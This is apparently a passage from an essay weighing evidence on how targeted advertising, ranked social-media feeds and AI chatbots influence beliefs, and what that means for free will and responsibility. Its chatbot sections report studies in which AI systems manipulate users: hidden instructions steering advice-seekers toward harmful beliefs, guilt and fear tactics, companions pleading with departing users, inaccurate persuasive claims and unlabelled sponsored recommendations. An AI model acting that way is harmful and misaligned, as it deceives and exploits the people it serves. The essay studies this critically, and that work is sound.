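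The truth effect is the best candidate for bypassing, because having heard something before is often a poor reason to believe it, and people don't realise how much it affects them. But Antonio can still look the claim up and change his mind. As long as he can, he is in much the same position as Carl, whose urges also came from a source that gave him no reasons.

Moody's argument does expose a weakness in Mele's 2019 condition, which covers only sudden changes. Suppose that Antonio's feed first makes him doubt one vaccine, then the doctors who recommend it, and then every newspaper that quotes those doctors. After five years, all the beliefs he would use to check a new claim from the feed have come from the feed too. Like Sally, he has lost the values and beliefs he could have used to judge the new ones, and it would be odd to hold him fully responsible just because the change took five years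 instead of one night. Mele's 1995 condition could excuse him, but only if the feed had bypassed his judgement and left him practically unable to give up what he now believes. To show that social media often does this, Moody would need evidence about how far feeds change people over years and how easily those people change back.

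## How much targeted advertising and ranked feeds change what people do

The ticket seller's figures for the effect of good timing were invented. Real figures are hard to get because platforms show an advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it, and many of them would have bought the product anyway.

An advertisement can seem more effective than it is if software shows it to people who were already likely to buy. Suppose 1,000 people see the concert advertisement and 42 of them buy tickets, about four times the rate among people who never saw it (10 in 1,000). If the software picked people who had been looking up the band, 40 of the 42 might have bought tickets anyway. The advertisement would then have caused two sales per thousand people, an effect of 0.2 percentage points. Advertisers would call this a lift of 5 per cent, because 42 is 5 per cent more than 40.

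### Experiments with a control group

To learn how many people would have bought without seeing an advertisement, researchers need a similar group who don't see it. Facebook offers a test that randomly divides an advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group, then enters the advertisement in the auctions for ad space shown to both. When the advertisement wins an auction for someone in the control group, Facebook shows that person the runner-up instead. The control group therefore sees what both groups would have seen without the campaign.

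Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, used 15 of these experiments to check the methods advertisers use when they have no control group. In half of the campaigns, those methods got the increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three, and they usually overestimated it. This is partly because people who spend a lot of time online see more advertisements and also do more of their shopping there.

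More detailed data don't solve the problem. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the comparison in *Close Enough?* with 663 Facebook experiments from 2019 and 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered more than 7 million people. The researchers had over 5,000 pieces of information about each user and used two statistical methods to estimate the effects without the control group. The table gives the median lifts.

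| What people did | Randomised experiment | Machine learning estimate | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 24% | 64% |

(The version that Gordon and colleagues published in 2023 puts the experimental lifts at 28, 19 and 6 per cent.) If advertisements typically raise purchases by 5 per cent and put nobody off buying, about 95 of every 100 people who buy after seeing one would have bought anyway. Judging advertising by how often people see an advertisement and then buy the product therefore greatly overstates its effect.

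These experiments compare showing an advertisement with showing none, but only among people the advertiser had already targeted, so they don't show how much the targeting added. Some of the campaigns also targeted people who had recently dealt with the company, many of whom were probably about to buy anyway. When a campaign is aimed at new customers, as the one that reached Alice was, the advertisements are likely to cause a larger share of the sales to people who see them.

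The figures in the table fit more than one explanation. Advertisements may be able to make people look, but people's judgement may take over when they have to pay. It is also possible that most buyers were regular customers who would have come back anyway.

### Matching the message to the personality

The best-known evidence that personal data make advertising more powerful is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers used a database that linked users' Likes to their answers on a personality questionnaire. People who liked the page "Stargate" tended to be introverted, for example, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers then wrote different advertisements for each audience.

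In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer advertised to women in an extraverted style and an introverted one. The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, roughly a liking for novelty. The third promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience, and the researchers compared the company's usual action-packed text with "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?"

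| Campaign | People reached | Bought or installed after the matched advertisement | After the other advertisement | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, 7 days | 3,129,993 | 0.0151% | 0.0098% | 0.0053 |
| Crossword app, 12 days | 84,176 | 0.66% | 0.51% | 0.15 |
| Puzzle game, 7 days | 534,250 | 0.37% | 0.32% | 0.05 |

Matz and colleagues correctly described the first result as a rise of about 50 per cent in purchases, which amounted to about 53 extra purchases for every million women who saw the advertisements.

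In the beauty campaign, 0.33 per cent of women clicked whether or not the advertisement was matched to them. Any extra purchases therefore arose either because the matched text continued to influence women after they reached the shop's website, or because it attracted clicks from women who were readier to buy. Matching raised clicks on the crossword advertisements from 1.1 to 1.5 per cent, but it increased installs only among people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the advertisement written for the other group.

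In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon (who also led the Facebook studies above) and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's delivery system had undone the random assignment. Matz and colleagues could choose an audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's software still picked which people in that audience saw it. The women who saw a matched advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw a mismatched one. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because if the software had only found better customers for one advertisement, that would not explain why each did better with its own audience. However, Facebook predicts how a particular person will respond to a particular advertisement, so it could have found better customers for each advertisement when it was shown to its matched audience.

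A newer experiment shows that such sorting happens. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, had language models write advertisements for a travel article and ran them in the UK for 12 hours without choosing any audience. Men made up 63 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement when it had a picture but no text, and 54 per cent when the text used language tailored to women. Some texts tailored to people over 55 reduced that group's share of the audience from 14 to 8 per cent. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) calls this sorting divergent delivery, and warns that a platform's own tests comparing two advertisements don't support the conclusions one could draw from a randomised experiment.

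El Fraihi and colleagues also tested whether tailoring an advertisement to people's age or sex led more of them to like, share, save or comment on it. Their campaigns ran for three days and reached about 12,700 people. The tailored versions did not consistently beat a version written for everyone. Among women, 21 per cent responded to the general text and 25 to 27 per cent to the tailored ones. Among older adults, 19 per cent responded to the general text and only 14 per cent to one of the tailored versions. The researchers acknowledge that their test has the same weakness as the one by Matz and colleagues. It also used language models from 2024.

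Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 experiments with an assignment that the platform could not disturb. The best overall evidence is *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 studies. The review found that digital records predict only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's personalities, and that messages tailored to personality have negligible effects on behaviour. After allowing for flaws in the studies, it found that the effect of the whole process, from data to changed behaviour, was close to zero.

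### When people say that they are persuaded

Results are more favorable to targeting in studies that ask people for their opinion of an advertisement. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky showed real political advertisements to groups of 440 and 804 people. Participants rated the advertisements as more persuasive when the content suited their own level of openness. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), a later study led by Matz, participants read AI-written advertisements for an iPhone. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion were willing to pay about $33 more after reading the version written for extraverts.

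Reviews of personalised advertising in general also find small positive effects. *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) combined 53 experiments and found a small advantage for personalised ads (reported in Randhawa, *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*).

But people's ratings may not predict what they do. El Fraihi and colleagues asked 800 people about advertisements that the researchers had tested on Meta's platforms. Men, women and young adults mostly preferred the general version, although it had done no better than the others in the test. Older adults thought their peers would like the version that had done significantly worse.

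Ratings are more useful for finding out whether people can discount an influence once they know about it. Susser and colleagues argue that an influence people notice becomes one more thing for them to take into account. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports three studies, with 1,767 participants in total, that tested this by adding pop-up warnings to political advertisements matched to personality. People still found the matched advertisements more persuasive. This suggests that a label alone would change little, but it doesn't refute Susser and colleagues, since someone can take a warning into account and still decide that the advertisement makes a good point.

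### Political advertising

Campaigns can also choose messages by testing them first, without relying on a theory of personality. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues showed political messages to one group of people and used the results to predict which message would work best on which kind of person. They then tested the predictions on new participants in a survey. On one of the two policies they studied, the targeted messages changed attitudes about 70 per cent more than the single best message for everyone. If the single best message would have raised support by 3 points, targeting would have raised it by about 5. On the other policy the advantage was much less clear. Using several facts about a person worked no better than using one, which counts against the idea that campaigns gain power over voters by collecting more data about them.

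Participants in such a survey read the message because researchers show it to them, and they give their opinion soon afterwards. During an election, many other messages compete for voters' attention. For *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta to remove political advertisements from some people's feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. The experiment included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. The Facebook users who kept their political advertisements saw an average of 23 a week.

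Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on what people knew, how much they disliked the other party, what they thought of Donald Trump, or whether they voted. The results rule out an effect on turnout larger than about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper prints this as 0.0069 percentage points, but its other figures indicate that the number is a proportion.) The researchers also tested removing only the kind of targeted advertisements that critics worry about most, which campaigns had aimed at uploaded lists of people, at visitors to their websites, or at users who resembled either group. These advertisements made up 62 per cent of political advertising on Facebook, and removing them made no reliable difference either.

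One reason is that the campaigns mostly used their data to advertise to their own supporters. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46 per cent asked for money and 26 per cent tried to persuade. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how campaigns behaved in 2020 than of what a campaign could do by concentrating on people who might change their minds. Still, undecided voters responded no differently from anyone else.

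The result for votes is less precise than the others. Democrats saw mainly Democratic advertisements and Republicans mainly Republican ones, so any effects on the two groups could cancel out in the average. Allcott and colleagues therefore looked at each party separately. They estimated that seeing all the advertisements gained a person's own party about 2 net votes per 100 people, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 4. A gain of 4 would be valuable to any campaign. Even an effect too small for this experiment to detect could be worth the money, because advertising costs only about $25 per thousand views.

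These experiments measure opinions and votes, but targeting might also affect how well people judge what they read. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes research on advertisements by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation. Voters from the ethnic group an advertisement targeted were less likely than others to spot misinformation in it. That looks like a reduced ability to recognise reasons, at least on one subject. But the research compared different groups of voters looking at the same material, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already agreed with it.

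### What feeds do to time and feelings

Ranked feeds keep people on a platform for longer. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which Meta showed some users the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 election. More than 20,000 people took part on each of Facebook and Instagram. Users with the newest-first feed spent roughly a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. Their political attitudes did not detectably change, although they saw different political posts. In a companion study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced how many posts from like-minded sources about 23,000 Facebook users saw by a third, and again found no detectable change in attitudes.

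Effects on feelings are usually small. In Facebook's 2012 experiment on emotion in news feeds, people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. That change is too small to notice in a friend, and the words people type are only a rough guide to how they feel.

Feelings about political opponents seem easier to change. In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. The extension moved posts up or down if they expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party when these posts were moved down, and about 2 points colder when they were moved up. Seeing fewer of them also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled.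 The researchers chose which posts to move, so the result is better evidence of what a feed could do than of what X's own ranking does.

### What feeds do to opinions

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's ranking without the company's help. They paid 4,965 active American users to keep to either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed, assigned at random, for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed before, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off, which earlier studies had not done. The table shows the changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

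| | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures in the left-hand column are probably not due to chance, but every figure in the right-hand column easily could be. Switching the ranking on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. Neither change affected which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other side, or how satisfied they were with their lives.

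The left-hand column comes from only about 1,200 people, so the estimates are rough. The change in views of Zelensky, for example, could plausibly be anything from 2 to 13 points. Nearly all of the change was among Republicans and independents. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects were small by conventional standards but had appeared after just seven weeks (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*).

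The researchers think the effect lasts because of whom people follow. X's ranked feed showed people less than half as many posts from news organisations as the newest-first feed did, and more from political activists. People who switched the ranking on began to follow more conservative activists. Those accounts also stayed in their newest-first feeds, where the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. This would explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect when they turned the ranking off, since their participants had already chosen whom to follow.

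It's a good explanation, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. No group switched the ranking on and later off again. The people who had avoided the ranked feed had made an unusual choice, and may have reacted to the feed differently from people who were used to it.

If the explanation is right, it supports Moody's argument that feeds can change the beliefs people use to judge later claims. But the mechanism is less sinister than the one he describes, because the users chose to follow those activists and could unfollow them with a click. Seven weeks is also too short to show whether people's opinions would drift back, or whether a feed can replace most of what someone believes.

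None of these feed experiments shows an effect on votes. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people deactivated Facebook before the 2020 election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivation reduced participants' self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold that the experiment's researchers had set in advance.

### What an effect size can show about free will

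The size of an effect is poor evidence about whether people responded to reasons. Suppose a pharmacy uses location data to tell people that a free flu clinic has opened on their street, and the share who get vaccinated rises from 10 to 20 per cent. That effect is larger than any in the advertising experiments above, but it takes away nobody's freedom, because the advertisement works by giving people a good reason they didn't have before. An advertisement that worked on only one person in ten thousand could be far worse if it made that person unable to stop doing what it promoted.

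The 53 extra purchases per million, like the ticket seller's invented clicks, could also have come from a few people who found the advertisement nearly irresistible. Researchers can look for such people only if they know which groups to compare. Allcott and colleagues compared voters by party, by race, by whether they had made up their minds and by how many advertisements they were likely to see. All of their participants were adults, so the study provides no evidence about teenagers. The researchers in these experiments did not report separate results for compulsive gamblers.

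Even when an advertisement changes someone's choice, its influence may have been weak. If Alice's reasons for and against going to the concert were almost evenly balanced, a brighter photograph of the band or a forecast of rain could have changed whether she bought a ticket. People who are close to deciding either way are the easiest to influence, and they may still be weighing their reasons well.

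Researchers could run Alice's imagined price test on real buyers. Suppose that when tickets cost $80, timing an advertisement well doubles sales from 1 to 2 per cent of viewers, and the researchers then raise the price to $800. If sales fall almost to zero with or without good timing, the people persuaded by the timing still cared about the price. If 2 per cent of those who see the well-timed advertisement keep buying at any price, the timing has stopped the price from mattering to them, which is a much better reason to think they have lost some control. Luguri and Strahilevitz varied the price like this in their study of dark patterns. Advertisers have little reason to do so, because they run experiments to find out whether an advertisement is profitable.

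## How AI chatbots change minds, and by what means

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections. If Alice had thought the concert tickets were too expensive, Sharely's software could have shown her the advertisement again, but it couldn't have asked what was bothering her and replied. A conversation with a chatbot therefore looks much more like ordinary argument than anything in a ranked feed does. Whether it really is argument matters to compatibilists, because someone who changes their mind for good reasons is using the capacity that Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires.

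### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people about 9 points, compared with 6 for a 200-word message that the same model wrote. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the chat's effect remained a month later.

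The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the models:

| What changed | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Sending the draft reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
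| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Critics of targeted persuasion have worried most about the method in the last row. The models received people's initial opinions and their explanations of them, and in some versions also facts such as age, gender and party. No way of using this information added more than a point.

Facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy the researchers tried. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in moral terms that might appeal to the listener, did worse than simply telling the chatbot to be persuasive. This is reassuring up to a point, since the chatbots did best when they gave people claims they could judge for themselves.

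The claims also became less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift people's views by 16 points while making about 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since one model told to make things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that accuracy fell because a model producing many supporting facts runs out of true ones.

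### Chatbots against champion debaters

A link between the number of claims and persuasion could have some other cause, so it helps to vary the number of claims deliberately. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots still moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters.

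The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The researchers then made a chatbot write short replies at human speed. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had since practised against the unrestricted version. Slowing a chatbot down changes more than the number of its claims, so this test doesn't fully isolate their effect. But listeners' ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were fell nearly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation.

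Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the short term, chatbots also increased donations to charity. When listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and the chatbot raised them by 21 pence.

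### Elections

Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). A conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the think tank AEI.

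When the researchers barred the chatbots from using facts and evidence, their persuasive effect fell by more than half, PsyPost reported. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to facts.

Chatbots are not always more persuasive than older forms of campaigning. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds about immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Among 5,267 participants, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the videos, even though a one-minute video is too short to include 37 claims. Making many claims may therefore be the best way for a chatbot to persuade, but not the only way to persuade people that well.

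### When personal data seem to help

Personal data mattered more in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of debates involving 900 people. Each participant spent about ten minutes arguing an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

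With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent who lacked it. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64 per cent of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human, and humans who had the information did no better than those who didn't.

The estimate is rough, since the increase in odds could plausibly be anything from 26 to 161 per cent. The chatbot also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A speaker who can make only one or two points needs to choose them well, and knowing the listener may help. A chatbot that makes dozens of claims has less need to know the listener, because at least one claim is likely to suit them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why more claims persuade more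 people.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that messages customised to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg's team found similar results in much larger experiments, so the best guess is that tailoring makes a chatbot's arguments slightly more persuasive but seldom decides whether they work.

### Whether manipulative tactics change more minds

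Unlike these experiments, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) was designed to compare manipulation with honest argument. The researchers define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, requires the persuader to be open about their goals.

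The experiments included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read a set of one-sided information cards. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one of the options. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of these people, and not to deceive the other half or invent misinformation.

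The researchers counted eight tactics in the conversations about policy, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency and attacks on people who disagreed. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when it had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it hadn't. But the instruction made no reliable difference to how many people changed their minds about policy.

Results on the other subjects were more mixed. On investments, the manipulative version strengthened more people's existing opinions but did not reverse more of them. On supplements, where the model was least persuasive overall, the manipulative version reversed more opinions. So the tactics sometimes made the model more persuasive, though not in proportion to how often it used them.

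Some tactics may even have backfired. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds if the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged others. But these are only correlations. The model might have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

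A bigger problem with reading the policy result as a victory for reason is that the experiments did not test every form of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues include misrepresentation in their definition, but their eight tactics cover only one form of it, false promises, and leave out false or one-sided facts. Both versions of the chatbot also hid their aims, so both might have been manipulating people on the account by Susser and colleagues, which makes hidden influence central. The experiments are better evidence that guilt trips and scare stories add little to an argument than that manipulation in general adds little.

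### Saying goodbye to a companion

Guilt may work better on someone who feels attached to the chatbot. DeepMind did not test companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, studied what happens on these apps when users say they are leaving.

The researchers examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly two out of five, the companion replied with an emotional appeal, such as a complaint that the user was leaving so soon, or a hint that it had something to show them. The researchers then tried similar replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies increased how much people engaged after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. (The multiple is large partly because people have little reason to keep writing after an ordinary goodbye.)

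Some participants stayed out of curiosity and others stayed to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. The appeals also made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app.

These replies come much closer than the political chatbots to bypassing someone's judgement. A user who says goodbye has usually decided that it is time to sleep or work. A hint about an unseen photograph is irrelevant to that decision, but it makes leaving less attractive for a moment. But a few extra minutes of irritated chatting is weak evidence of compulsion, and most people who stay to complain could presumably leave if they had a strong reason to. A worse case would be a lonely user who, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, gives in every night and wishes they didn't. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments can't show how common this is, because they tested short conversations,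 not long relationships.

### When the chatbot hides its aim

Voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments changed their minds even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. People might respond differently to a chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief.

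Other participants talked with the same chatbot through an interface that exposed its tactics. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could open a suspect reply to see which phrase was the problem, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it served. These participants moved only 3.3 points.

The result contrasts with the pop-up warnings about personality-matched political advertisements, which had almost no effect. One explanation is that learning your adviser is working against you gives you a reason to doubt its claims, while learning that an advertisement was chosen to suit your personality does not. If that is right, people in both studies responded sensibly to what they had learned, and those who never saw the disclosure about the adviser lacked information more than the ability to use it.

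An interface like this would be hard to build for ordinary chatbots. Smith and colleagues could show participants the tactic planned for each reply because they had access to the chatbot's private plans. When two of the researchers labeled 100 replies without the plans, they agreed only moderately, and an automatic classifier barely agreed with them. If people who study manipulation can't reliably identify the manipulative sentence, most users won't be able to either.

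But hiding an aim also limits what a chatbot can say. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 Americans to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against its users' opinions on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. At the end, some of the other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

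| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect, in standard deviations** | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| **Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points** | 1 | 21 |
| **Typical length of the argument in a conversation** | 54 words | 212 words |

The assistant found a chance to make its argument in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it. Those who did changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation. Users of the hidden version were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and less willing to keep using it. Such suspicion can weaken persuasion, as DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

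Velez and colleagues told the assistant to be restrained, so a less cautious company might persuade users more. But it would have to argue at greater length or more often, and more users would notice, which is a real obstacle in politics.

### Sponsored answers

The obstacle is much smaller in shopping. Few people ask a chatbot about universal basic income, but anyone who asks one which running shoes to buy gives it a chance to influence the purchase.

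Companies have begun to combine advertising with chatbots. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the advertisements they see on its platforms in much of the world. In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and not let advertisers influence those answers.

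An experiment by Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) suggests that it matters whether advertising is kept separate from a chatbot's answers. Each of the 179 participants used a chatbot that either recommended no sponsored products, included targeted recommendations in its answers without labelling them, or included them with labels. People had trouble noticing the unlabelled advertisements and tended to rate the answers containing them more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they found it manipulative and intrusive.

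Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells a runner that a certain shoe is light, durable and on sale, but leaves out that the manufacturer paid for the mention. The runner can still compare prices or keep her old pair, so she buys the shoes freely. Most people allow for a shop assistant's enthusiasm, as Alice could allow for a ticket seller's, but the runner thinks she is getting advice and so has no reason to be sceptical. She has probably also told the chatbot about her budget, and perhaps about her bad knee, to get good advice.

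### Too many facts to check

Hidden payment is easy to criticise, but it is harder to say what, if anything, is wrong with a chatbot that openly argues for a policy and supports it with dozens of facts.

The facts a chatbot presents may be false, and listeners are bad at telling when they are. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought it had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Rand told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission."

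People may also have no time to check a chatbot's claims. The conversations in the first of those experiments typically lasted 14 minutes. At 37 claims per conversation, a participant would see a new claim about every 23 seconds, while also reading the rest of the reply and writing an answer.

Most listeners would have been about as convinced if the chatbot's claims had been false. This may not be a failure to respond to reasons, though it looks like one, because people constantly rely on claims they can't check. A patient who takes a doctor's word about a drug interaction would probably believe a false warning just as readily, and we don't conclude that patients can't respond to reasons.

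If a good doctor warns a patient against combining two drugs, the patient's decision depends on the facts even though she can't check them herself, because the doctor would have told her if the drugs were safe together. By contrast, the chatbot in Lin and colleagues' American experiment was randomly assigned a candidate to support, and it would have found facts for the other one just as readily. When a voter moved 4 points towards Harris, the shift depended on a random draw and not on anything Harris or Trump had done.

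The voter may still meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard, like the drivers who believed a stranger about the closed road. Her position is more troubling on Graff's account of autonomy. Someone who follows persuasive chatbots' advice in many decisions could respond sensibly to everything she is told and still live largely by unsound reasons.

It would be different if the number of claims stopped people from weighing them. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data fit several explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a reader finds convincing. In either case, readers are judging the claims. But they might instead take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing what is on it. A chatbot could then convince them by adding claims that hardly bear on the question.

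The way the effects faded is weak evidence against this last explanation. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, but people persuaded by a chatbot kept at least as large a share of the change as those persuaded by a person. A direct test would be to pad a short, strong argument with weak or irrelevant facts. If the padding made the argument more persuasive, the chatbot would be exploiting a shortcut in people's thinking.

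### How giving reasons can wrong someone

The philosophers Mitchell and Douglas argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024) that even persuasion by good reasons can wrong the person it persuades. They set conditions strict enough that any influence meeting them would uncontroversially count as rational persuasion, then argue that such influence can still share some of the features that make manipulation and similar methods wrong. They think online platforms make this kind of wrong especially likely. They treat it as a reason against such persuasion that other considerations might outweigh.

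Suppose Alice has told a chatbot that she feels left out. Its owner sells memberships of a social club, and the chatbot gives her five true and relevant reasons to join, chosen because they work on people who feel as she does. It leaves out her French, which it also has on record, because mentioning it would make her less likely to join. Even if every step of her reasoning is sound, she could complain that the chatbot used what she had confided in it for someone else's profit. Gorin's story of Jacques makes a similar point, though with a far worse outcome, because Jacques's cousin James used only arguments.

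One reply is that Alice remains free to weigh the reasons. She can reject them, ask for the drawbacks or think about it overnight. Protecting adults from true and relevant reasons also seems disrespectful, because it treats them as unable to judge. And if one-sided argument wronged people, every barrister and campaigner would be wronging people.

Jurors, however, also hear from an opposing barrister, whose job is to supply what the first one leaves out, and they know which side each barrister is on. Alice has neither advantage. The reply is also about her freedom, while Mitchell and Douglas's thesis is about how someone treated her, so both can be correct. If the chatbot gave Alice only good reasons and she was able to weigh them, she joined the club of her own free will, but she may still have been wronged.

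The practical value of the freedom to weigh reasons depends on whether people use it. Chatbots make it unusually easy to use, because a user can ask for the other side of the argument and often get a good answer. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people whose interface exposed the chatbot's tactics asked for another perspective in 5.5 per cent of their messages and carried on with the conversation in about 39 per cent.

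## Whether small influences on many people add up to a loss of autonomy

Suppose an advertising campaign for running shoes reaches ten million people and raises the share who buy a pair that month from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. That is 20,000 extra buyers, which may make the campaign a great success. If it dissuaded nobody from buying, the other 9,980,000 people, or 99.8 per cent, did what they would have done anyway.

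(If it did put some people off, it changed more decisions than the sales figures suggest. Winning over 70,000 people and annoying 50,000 would also produce 20,000 extra buyers, but it would change 120,000 decisions.)

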